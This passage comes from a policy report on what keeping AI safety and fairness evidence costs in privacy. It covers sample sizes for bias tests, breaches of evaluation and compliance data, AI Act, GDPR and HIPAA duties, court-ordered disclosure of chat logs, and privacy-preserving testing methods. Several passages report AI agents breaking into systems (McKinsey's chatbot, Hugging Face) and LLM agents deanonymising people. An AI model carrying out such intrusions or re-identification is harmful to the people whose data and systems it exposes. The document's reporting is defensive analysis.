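n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The last column shows how long the bank needs to collect the records if the smaller group makes up 1 in 200 of its 2,000 applicants a day.

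| Error rates to tell apart | Records per group | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 683 | 68 days |
| 10% and 12.5% | about 2,500 | 250 days |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 | 4 years |

Halving the difference nearly quadruples the number of records, because the difference is squared in the formula.

Six months of logs hold about 366,000 decisions, but only about 1,830 of them concern the smaller group. That is enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 15%, but not from one of 12.5%. To distinguish 10% from 12.5%, the bank has to keep 250 days of logs, which hold half a million decisions.

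The bank also has to know who belongs to the group. If the group is an ethnic minority and the bank asks every applicant, it will collect special category data on 500,000 people to find 2,500. It then needs the full file on many of them to work out which decisions were wrong. A supervisor who asks for more convincing evidence of fairness may therefore be unintentionally asking the bank to build a much larger store of sensitive data.

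### Breaches of safety and compliance evidence

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet, and few companies have written files for them. The documented breaches therefore involve other kinds of evidence.

The largest took place at the OCC itself. In February 2025 Microsoft noticed unusual activity between an administrator account and OCC staff mailboxes. An intruder had used the account to read emails and attachments. In a letter to bank chief executives that April, the OCC (2025) confirmed that these included information banks had provided for supervision. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that hackers spied on more than 100 accounts for over a year. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* gives an estimate of more than 150,000 emails and dates the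 first access to June 2023.

Banks regularly send the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their own security. When Robertson and colleagues wrote their article, the OCC had not told banks whether the hackers had obtained any of these assessments. Any they had obtained would have served as a guide to attacking the banks, written by the banks' own experts. The assessments were compliance evidence, since banks produced them to satisfy a supervisor, but none of the accounts suggests that they concerned AI.

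In response, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon paused electronic information sharing with the OCC. Citigroup, which was under stricter supervision because of a consent order, did not. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the pause "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". That may be too strong, because examiners on the banks' premises could still see the records they needed. But a supervisor that cannot protect evidence will find it harder to get, and its supervision may suffer.

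In May 2026, a bug in METR's public viewer for test transcripts made unpublished data from its AI model evaluations accessible to outsiders. The database should have contained only results from less sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some from more sensitive ones. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken any data.

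Two months earlier, attackers had stolen a key that gave METR access to public models. They used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing and produce so many odd error messages that the theft did not stand out. Other organisations that test heavily could easily miss a similar theft for the same reason.

Testing tools attract thieves because they hold access keys as well as test records. Braintrust, whose platform evaluates and monitors AI applications, discovered on 4 May 2026 that hackers had entered one of its cloud accounts and had probably reached the keys customers use to access AI models. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the breach affected at least one customer and that three others had seen suspicious jumps in usage. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security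 told SecurityWeek that every such tool "becomes a credential warehouse". Braintrust said it had contained the incident, according to its breach notice, quoted in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026). As far as the reports show, the hackers took keys and not test results.

In a similar intrusion in October, someone used an inactive account and a flaw in the settings to obtain 29 keys belonging to Comet, which makes the evaluation tool Opik. Opik can have a second model grade the first one's answers, and it needs a key to call that second model. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) infers the likely method from Comet's repair. The intruder could have changed the address for requests while leaving the saved key in place, which would have made Opik send the key to the intruder's own server. Comet learned of the intrusion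 from an AI provider and says that the intruder touched no customer data.

The dispute over the compliance start-up Delve also began with leaked evidence. *Delve*, by the anonymous author deepdelver, describes an email telling a few hundred clients that their audit reports had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, blames an attacker who bought the service under false pretences and copied its audit tracking spreadsheet. The accounts differ on who was at fault, but in both, Delve had gathered many clients' compliance records, mostly on security and privacy, in one file and lost control of it.

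### Breaches of similar data

Leaks of ordinary AI logs are often much larger. These leaks are only analogies, because companies kept the logs mainly to run a service, but a log kept as evidence could contain the same information and be stored in the same kind of database.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found, within minutes of looking, a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it. In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, Fowler (2026) describes finding 3.7 million transcripts and recordings from an AI customer service assistant, left with similar carelessness without a password or encryption. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026)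 reports that a storage area of the AI service 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, although nobody confirmed malicious access.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* calls one such exposure a familiar mistake, made worse because the company logged every interaction for training or quality purposes. It also describes a February 2026 test in which an AI agent built by the security firm CodeWall broke into McKinsey's internal chatbot and gained access to 46.5 million messages in plain text in less than two hours.

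Criminals also have such agents. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). METR's attackers also used agents to search for weaknesses. Agents probably make a forgotten test set less safe, because finding it no longer requires a person to search for days.

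A leaked log can also lead to a second attack. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, explains that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what its coding agents had done. Some traces contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed, and these led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace. Developers who installed it could have been harmed even if they didn't appear in any trace. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that the incident also exposed the chats of some users of Notion's AI assistant.

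Test records can also contain sensitive data. After its own incident in August 2026, the software testing company Cypress told customers to replace any secrets they had put into recorded test results.

The harm from a breach depends largely on what data the breached organization held. When hackers broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, they obtained limited data about some users, but no chats, passwords or keys. The breach could have been worse for OpenAI's customers if OpenAI had sent Mixpanel a full copy of its logs.

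### Would the data exist anyway?

Requiring proof of safety creates some new sensitive data and more copies of existing data, though most of the raw records would exist anyway. A bank has to keep loan files, a hospital has to keep X-rays, and DeepSeek logged a million events without a regulator requiring it. But without a demand for proof, the bank would have no list of applicants' ethnic origins, and the evaluator, the auditor and the supervisor would have no copies. The banks' security assessments would have existed without the OCC, but OCC staff would not have had them in their mailboxes.

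A more serious objection is that weak testing hurts more people than leaks do. Suppose the tool is wrong about 15% of self-employed applicants and 10% of everyone else. With 200 self-employed applicants a day, the gap causes ten additional wrong decisions a day, or 3,650 a year. The bank needs 1,366 records, 683 from each group, to detect the gap. If the test set has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the expected number of people exposed that year is about 14. A leak can do more damage than a refused loan, though many victims never notice any effect. Even so, the difference between 14 people exposed and 3,650 additional wrong decisions a year is a strong argument for running the test.

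The same argument is weaker for a full log. With the same 1% chance, a log of 366,000 decisions would expose an expected 3,660 people a year, or about 25,600 if seven organisations each hold a copy. The log has other uses, such as explaining a refusal to an applicant, but it is hard to see why all seven organisations would need the whole log.

Small groups are a harder case. If the same gap affects an ethnic minority that makes up 1 in 200 applicants, it causes only about 180 extra wrong decisions a year. To find 683 members of the group, the bank would have to ask about 137,000 applicants for their ethnic origin. If it kept all the answers, the expected number of applicants whose answers are exposed would be 1,370 a year. How the bank collects and stores the answers therefore matters as much as whether it runs the test.

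Poor evidence can also put data at risk. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that 493 of 494 leaked security reports contained nearly identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors. Outsiders could compare the reports only because they had leaked. Some of the companies involved handle the health information of millions of Americans. Kaushik says the posts about Delve used data out of context. If the allegations are true, the missing security checks endangered far more people than the leaked reports did.

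A bank might respond by testing on fewer people. With 100 records from each group, it would have only about a 19% chance of detecting the gap between 10% and 15%, so it would probably conclude that the tool treats the two groups equally. It would still hold sensitive data on 200 people.

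## Duties to keep and disclose evidence against duties to limit and delete data

A bank that keeps enough records to test its scoring tool properly also has to justify keeping them. The GDPR lets an organisation collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and keep them in identifiable form only while that purpose lasts (storage limitation). It also gives people a right to have their data erased. The AI Act's duties, as they stand in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, often seem to require the opposite:

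| Record | Duty to keep or disclose | Duty to limit or delete |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and quality management files | The provider keeps them until ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18) | Personal data in the files must serve that purpose |
| Logs | Provider and deployer each keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Log no more personal data than necessary, then delete them |
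| Training, validation and test data | Market surveillance authorities get full access where their tasks require it (Article 74) | Keep identifiable data only while necessary; special category data need an exception from a general ban |
| Source code | Authorities get access if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have failed or run out (Article 74) | Authorities must keep it confidential (Article 78) |

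Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR generally overrides the other. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, apart from special rules on bias testing and supervised experiments called regulatory sandboxes.

### Conflicts that mostly disappear

The ten-year duty in Article 18 conflicts with deletion duties less than its length suggests, because it covers documents and not logs or data sets. A test report can record that the tool refused 60 of 1,000 self-employed borrowers who had repaid, without identifying any of them. The ten years run from the date the system goes on the market, so a provider that launched a tool in January 2028 could lawfully delete the tool's file in January 2038, even if banks were still using the tool.

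Article 12 of the AI Act requires a system to record relevant events, not every input. Even for remote biometric identification, the one use with a list of minimum contents, the only input data the log must include is data that led to a match. To explain why it refused a loan, a bank needs the figures its tool received, but not a second copy of the applicant's payslip. It can log a reference to the loan file, as long as nobody later overwrites the figures there.

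The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where EU or national law requires an organisation to process the data. Each law therefore seems to make an exception for the other. The GDPR sets no retention periods of its own, so the most sensible reading is probably that it seldom shortens the six months but does limit what goes into the log.

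Article 78 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reduces the conflict between these duties when authorities seek access. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. Article 74 allows remote access, so an inspector can examine a test set on the vendor's server without taking a copy. That leaves less data exposed if the authority is breached, as the OCC was.

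### Conflicts that remain

A bank can rely on the AI Act to justify keeping logs only once the Act's duties apply to the tool, which for stand-alone systems will be December 2027 at the earliest. A bank that stores six months of logs today needs another justification, such as a national rule on lending records or its own legitimate interest in finding errors. If it relies on legitimate interest, it must weigh that interest against those of applicants, who can object.

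Small groups create a second conflict, because the bank must keep logs for longer to detect gaps in their error rates. For a group that makes up 1 in 200 applicants, it may need 250 days of logs to detect a moderate gap. Six months is only the minimum retention period, and the period must suit the system's purpose, so the bank could defend 250 days if it recorded the calculation. Detecting a gap of one percentage point would require four years of logs, or about 2.9 million decisions, and keeping them that long would be much harder to defend.

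### Special category data and the search for bias

The sharpest conflict concerns data such as ethnic origin and health, which the GDPR bans organisations from processing unless an exception applies. The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. Article 10(5) originally limited this exception to providers of high-risk systems, but Article 4a now extends it to deployers and other AI systems. In a recital, the European Union justifies the exception by calling bias detection a "substantial public interest", one of the grounds the GDPR recognises. As an example, it describes a tool that scores applications for public permits, where bias could exclude whole groups from a service.

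The processing must be strictly necessary, which in practice means that no less intrusive method would work about as well and that the organisation uses no more data than the method needs. If the bank has asked 500,000 applicants for their ethnic origin to find 2,500 members of a minority, it needs only about 2,500 others for the comparison and would struggle to justify keeping the remaining 495,000 answers.

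Article 4a adds six conditions, all of which the bank must meet:

| Condition | What the bank might do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Show that invented applicants do not reveal how the tool treats real ones |
| Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes and keep the answers out of the lending and marketing systems |
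| Strict, documented control of access | Let two analysts open the data and record each time they do |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Run the test itself |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Delete the answers when the corrected tool passes |
| A record of why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do | Write a dated explanation before collecting anything |

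Read literally, the ban on access by other parties stops the bank from sending applicants' ethnic origins to the vendor or an independent tester, even if either could run a better test. The ban also seems to conflict with the authorities' full access to a provider's test data. An authority would probably prevail because Article 74 expressly grants that access, but Article 4a contains no exception for it. It is also unclear whether a cloud company that stores the data on the bank's instructions counts as another party.

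Under the deletion rule, a bank that corrects a bias must then delete the data that revealed it. If someone disputes the result a year later, the bank can produce its report, but nobody can repeat the test. If the bias returns in a retrained version of the tool, the bank has to collect the data again.

Article 4a lifts only the ban on processing special category data, so the bank still needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR. A provider of a high-risk system can point to its duty to look for bias. Article 4a expressly creates no such duty for deployers, so a bank that uses a bought tool would need another basis. Applicants also do not have to answer the question. If people who fear discrimination refuse more often than others, the test may miss the cases that matter most.

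### The dispute over the exception

The European Commission's proposal in the register of the Council of the EU presented the wider exception as a way to help organisations comply with data protection law. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepted that undetected bias can harm individuals and society. But they wanted to restore the "strictly necessary" standard, which the Commission's draft had lowered to "necessary", as Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

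They also wanted to limit the exception to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious", according to Mondaq. eucrim reports that they were particularly worried about broad or abusive use of it for systems that are not high-risk.

Legislators restored the strict necessity requirement but did not require the risk to be serious. For deployers and for systems outside the high-risk category, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This condition excludes trivial uses, such as checking whether a film recommendation tool suits all tastes equally well, but a fairly small effect on a fundamental right could still meet it.

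Industry associations broadly supported the extension because a company that can be sued for discrimination needs a lawful way to check for it. Many civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a retreat from fundamental rights. Critics concerned about workers also object that the safeguards are largely internal, so an employer decides whether it needs its staff's health data and whether it has protected that data well enough.

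Without the exception, many organisations could not measure ethnic bias, and the people it harms would have less chance of proving it. Critics correctly object that nobody has to approve the processing in advance, but regular inspection of the written justifications would address this better than a return to the narrower rule.

### Patient data in the United States

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) similarly limits how most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and companies that handle patient data for them, may use patient records. A hospital may use records without patients' permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include assessing and improving the quality of care. A silent test of X-ray software on the hospital's own patients would usually qualify, provided it uses only the minimum necessary data.

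The rules are stricter if the hospital runs the same test as research, to produce knowledge that applies elsewhere. It then generally needs each patient's authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or an agreement on the use of a data set without direct identifiers. The software company can receive X-rays to run a test on the hospital's behalf under a contract that HIPAA prescribes. If the company wants to use the X-rays to improve its own product, it will normally need authorisations or de-identified data.

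HIPAA recognises two methods of de-identification:

- Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers, most address details and all parts of dates except the year. It must group ages over 89 together, and it must not know of any way to identify a patient from what is left.
- Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the method and the results.

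Safe Harbor is easier to check but can remove data that a test needs. For instance, a tester needs the order of events within a hospital stay to judge whether the sepsis model gives early warning, and records that give only the year don't include it. An expert might approve data that keep the number of hours between events, but HIPAA sets no figure for a "very small" risk, so two experts could disagree about the same data set.

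HIPAA does not restrict data properly de-identified by either of its two methods. The GDPR may still apply to those data if someone has a reasonable means of identifying the patients, so a company that tests in both markets cannot assume that a data set de-identified under HIPAA is anonymous under the GDPR. HIPAA gives patients no general right to have their data erased, though they can see their records and request corrections.

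### When a court demands the logs

Before an American trial, each side can demand documents and data from the other in a process called discovery. The material must be relevant and the demand proportionate to the case. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant data, even if its privacy policy promises deletion.

The best-known dispute over AI logs arose from the copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Times wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its journalism. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. Most of these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The court ended the general duty to preserve new logs that autumn, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

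The parties also fought over how many conversations OpenAI had to disclose. OpenAI's own account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, says the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion. The two sides later settled on a sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes it as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business customers and developers who use OpenAI's models through its API.

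OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. In December she repeated that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given that it would de-identify the logs and a protective order would restrict their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

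District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The proceeding combines 16 copyright lawsuits, according to the National Law Review (2026). OpenAI says it has complied with the orders.

De-identification reduces the risk to users but is unlikely to remove it at this scale. If the process missed a name or other identifying detail in only 1 in 1,000 of the 20 million conversations, 20,000 would still contain one. But removing more text can make the data less useful. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that the sample allegedly contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable.

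In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding tools that could search them, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports.

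The publishers also allege, according to Сизов, that OpenAI had already collected about 78 million anonymised conversations to measure infringement internally. If so, OpenAI had built a test set to study its own model's behaviour, and its opponents in court would want it. Applicants suing a bank for discrimination would want its file on biased refusals just as much.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial. OpenAI therefore had to disclose its users' conversations before any court had decided whether it infringed the publishers' copyright.

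A bank that lends in both Germany and Ohio could face a more direct conflict. An American court can order it to produce its logs on German applicants even though the GDPR restricts their transfer. The court should take the foreign law into account, but under a 1987 Supreme Court decision, such a law does not automatically prevent the order.

### Whether test reports can stay secret

In the United States, legal privilege may not protect a company from having to disclose unfavorable test results. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a lawyer's letter about a biased tool may be privileged, but the tool's error rates are not.

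Having lawyers commission a report does not always protect it from disclosure. After a data breach in 2019, the American bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, largely because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared it with about fifty employees and four regulators. By the same reasoning, test reports that the AI Act requires would be unlikely to qualify for work-product protection.

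To encourage testing, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender keep the results of a voluntary self-test for discrimination privileged if it takes corrective action when it finds a likely violation. This narrow privilege covers only tests that create information the loan files do not contain. Running invented applicants through a scoring tool might qualify, but comparing past refusals by group would not.

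The EU Court of Justice held in 2010 that companies cannot claim privilege for communications with their in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations. The AI Office is part of the Commission and may well take the same view, though no court has ruled on this under the AI Act.

### A refused applicant asks for erasure

Suppose the bank refuses a loan on 1 February 2028, using the new scoring tool. On 1 March the applicant asks it to erase everything it holds about her. The bank normally has a month to answer, and it should not treat all its records alike:

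| Record | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| Log entry with the tool's version, the figures it used, the score and the clerk's decision | Keep it until at least 1 August, because the AI Act requires this |
| Payslips and bank statements | Delete them unless another law or a likely legal claim requires them |
| Copy of her application in a test set | Delete it, or show why the test still needs it |
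| Her answer about ethnic origin | Delete it, or show why it is still strictly necessary for finding or correcting bias |
| Copies at the vendor | Tell the vendor what the bank has erased, so that it can act too |

Financial institutions keep these logs as part of their records under financial law, which may require a longer retention period. The bank should name the specific rule in its reply, because she cannot check whether the bank is right if it only mentions "regulatory reasons".

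Full erasure might not be in her interest. If she suspects that the tool discriminated against her, the log entry may be her best evidence. Before requesting erasure, she could ask for a copy of her data and an explanation of the decision. Under the GDPR, she can also ask the bank to keep data it no longer needs if she needs them for a legal claim. The bank would then store the entry but could do little else with it without her consent.

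After 1 August the bank needs a reason to keep the entry. It could argue that she might still sue, but that argument applies to everyone it refuses. If it kept every entry for the three years in which applicants can bring claims, at 600 refusals a day it would hold about 657,000 entries, compared with about 110,000 if it deleted them after six months. A data protection authority might accept the argument for a short entry under restricted access, but probably not for complete loan files.

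If she sues in July, the bank can and should suspend deletion of her entry. It will probably also need the entries of the applicants a court would compare her with, including some who have asked for erasure themselves.

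## Ways to show safety while exposing less data

A bank can reduce the data its safety evidence exposes by methods ranging from recording less in its logs to running tests inside encrypted hardware. It should usually start with the simple methods, which are cheap, because the technical ones mostly protect data the bank has already decided it needs.

### Log design

A log that refers to the loan file instead of copying payslips can also store a hash of each payslip, a short code computed from the document. Altering a payslip changes its hash, so an inspector can use the stored hash to confirm that the payslip in the loan file is the one the tool read.

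Short items need more protection than a plain hash. If the bank stored a plain hash of a monthly income, a thief could hash every income from €1 to €20,000 in well under a second and look for the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

With language models, the full text is often the most useful evidence. The bank could keep it only for answers that an officer corrected and for a random 1 in 100 of the rest. But if a fault affects 100 conversations and no officer notices it, the bank will have only about one full example to study.

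Separate encryption keys limit what a thief can do with a stolen log. The bank replaces names with codes and stores the list matching codes to names in a different department, encrypted with a different key. This protection fails if one administrator holds both keys. Using a new key each month also makes deletion easier, because destroying May's key makes every copy of May's log unreadable, including forgotten backups.

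The bank can also delete in stages:

| Age of the entry | What the bank keeps |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | The whole entry |
| 6 months to 250 days | Version, score, decision, any later correction and the group needed for error rates |
| Over 250 days | Monthly counts of decisions and errors by group |

The second stage gives the bank time to detect a moderate gap in a small group's error rate. Complaints, lawsuits and financial law may require exceptions. This design fits the AI Act's rules on logs. Before relying on it, the bank should try to explain ten old refusals from the log, since a supervisor may ask it to do the same.

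### Inspection on site and contracts

An auditor who wants to see 50 refusals can read them on the bank's computer and take away notes rather than copies. If only the bank and the vendor hold copies, instead of seven organisations, the chance of a breach in a year falls from 6.8% to about 2%, still assuming a 1% risk for each holder.

On-site inspection takes everyone more time, and the auditor cannot repeat the analysis later at the office. The bank might also show only its tidiest records. The auditor should therefore choose the records and save a hash of the whole data set, so that the bank cannot swap the data unnoticed before the next visit.

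For larger tests, a developer can send its software to where the data are held. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI on data that never leave the institution holding them. The maker of the X-ray software could send its program to the hospital and receive only a result such as "45 of 50 cases found". The hospital would need the computers and staff to run the test.

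Regulators have good reason to accept such arrangements. The AI Act lets authorities examine data remotely, and a recital mentions bringing algorithms to the data as a way to protect privacy. But authorities and notified bodies can insist on fuller access if they need it.

If an evaluator must have a copy, the contract can limit which fields it receives, which staff may open them and when it must delete them. It can also forbid other uses, such as training a model. Such terms cost little, and the GDPR already requires a contract when another company processes personal data on the bank's behalf. But contracts still depend on trust. Trask and colleagues note that private test prompts could accidentally end up in a model's training data even if the developer has promised not to log them.

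The bank can partly check its evaluator by adding invented applicants, each with its own email address, to the copy. If a message reaches one of these addresses after the deletion date, someone probably kept or leaked the data. If no message arrives, the bank has learned very little.

### Pseudonymised test data

To pseudonymise a test set, the bank replaces names and account numbers with codes. The test still works, because a scoring tool should not use names. But the remaining details may identify people. In a postal area with 10,000 residents, there are about 58,000 possible combinations of sex and birth date, so roughly 84% of residents would have a unique combination. A credit test rarely needs the exact birth date, so the bank can give only the age in years, in which case about 60 people share each combination of sex and age.

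AI agents have made it easier to identify people from such details. Netflix once published film ratings without names, and researchers matched some of them to public profiles on a film website. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a similar task. In the setting with the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. The agents also identified people from redacted conversations with AI systems, so deleting names from a chat log does not guarantee anonymity.

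Results vary a good deal with the material. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) estimates that at least 9 of 125 participants in a data set were identified. A row of loan figures offers less to search for online than an interview about someone's research, so the risk is probably lower for the credit-scoring tool, but an applicant's employer or former partner might still recognise the figures.

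The AI Act expects pseudonymisation as one of several safeguards for bias tests with special category data. A regulator will therefore accept it as protection, but will usually not treat pseudonymised data as anonymous.

### Synthetic test data

Synthetic data describe people who do not exist. The simplest kind is a pair of invented applicants who differ in one detail, such as parental leave. If the tool gives the applicant on leave a lower score, the bank has found a fault without using anyone's data. A thousand such pairs cost almost nothing to make, but they show only how the score changes with that detail, not how many real applicants the tool wrongly refuses.

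To estimate that number, the bank can train a generator, a model that learns the patterns in real records and produces new ones. Results on the new records will match those on real data only if the generator has reproduced the patterns that cause errors. NIST (2025) warns in a draft of its Privacy Framework that the process may skew distributions and introduce biases that carry over into later uses.

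Rare cases are especially difficult to synthesise. If the real data include only 20 seasonal workers, the generator may leave them out, which hides the tool's errors on such workers, or copy their records almost unchanged, which exposes them. Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso found in 2022 that synthetic data offered no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation methods.

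The bank should therefore compare the tool's results on synthetic applicants with its results on a smaller set of real ones. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 9% of synthetic self-employed applicants but 14% of 683 real ones. The true rate for real applicants is probably between 11% and 17%, so the synthetic set understates the problem. If the two rates agree, the bank can share the synthetic set with evaluators and keep the real one private.

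Trying synthetic data first also fits the AI Act's conditions for bias tests. For important error rates, a supervisor will probably still want results from real data.

### Differential privacy

Even a summary can reveal something about one person. If the bank reports 102 wrong decisions among 683 applicants, someone who knows whether the decision was wrong for 682 of them can work out the last one by subtraction. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the result.

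A calculation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

Any result is then almost as likely whatever that person's record contains. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

For a count, the bank can add noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at x is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). One person's record changes the count by at most 1, and changing x by 1 changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

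With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 errors. For 683 applicants that is 0.2 percentage points, so the bank might report 15.1% instead of 14.9%. Sampling only 683 applicants already gives the rate a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the noise barely adds to it. Someone who thought there was a 15% chance that a particular applicant was among the errors could raise that estimate to at most 32% after seeing the reported rate, even if they knew every other applicant's outcome.

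The noise matters more for small groups. With only 20 applicants, its standard deviation is 7 percentage points. It also matters more when the bank publishes many figures about the same people, because the values of ε add up. To publish 20 figures with a total ε of 1, the bank would have to use an ε of 0.05 for each, which raises the standard deviation to about 4 points. That could hide a gap between error rates of 10% and 15%, so the bank should decide in advance which figures it needs to publish.

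Differential privacy suits reports to the public or to other buyers, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. It does not protect the bank's records from a thief who breaks in, or help a supervisor investigate why the bank refused one person.

### Evaluation inside secure hardware

Sometimes a test needs real records from one organisation and a secret model from another. Such a test can run in a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the cloud company running the machine cannot read it. The processor can also sign a report of which software the enclave is running, and outsiders can check that report through remote attestation.

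A bias test could work like this:

1. The bank and the vendor agree on the test code and on which results may leave the enclave.
2. Each checks the signed report to confirm that the enclave is running that code.
3. The vendor sends its model and the bank sends its applicants' records, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed counts and shuts down.

When two parties use an enclave, neither sees the other's data. This might let a bank test a vendor's model using data on applicants' ethnic origin despite the AI Act's ban on other parties accessing such data, though the Act does not specify whether using an enclave complies with that ban.

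Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's cloud. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models, and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At 100 tokens an answer, 500 answers would take about seven and a half hours in the enclave and four minutes on the GPU.

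The paper reports an extra cost of 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure covers only the switch to an ordinary processor. The enclave more than doubled the cost again, to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The 500 answers would still cost less than $3. Compression also lowered accuracy. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on one benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU.

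Enclaves that include a GPU have since made the method much faster. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that protection lengthened delays by about 21% for Mistral-7B and 27–30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a speed loss of about 1.5–3% for a model with 229 billion parameters on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. With standard software that lacked the right settings, the loss was 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and may have an interest in low figures, but they compared runs on the same machine with the protection on and off.

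Trask and colleagues used the method to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on secret prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The test ran inside an enclave with one H100 GPU. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The evaluation institute AVERI encrypted the prompts and judged the answers, so Google never saw the prompts and AVERI never saw the model. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

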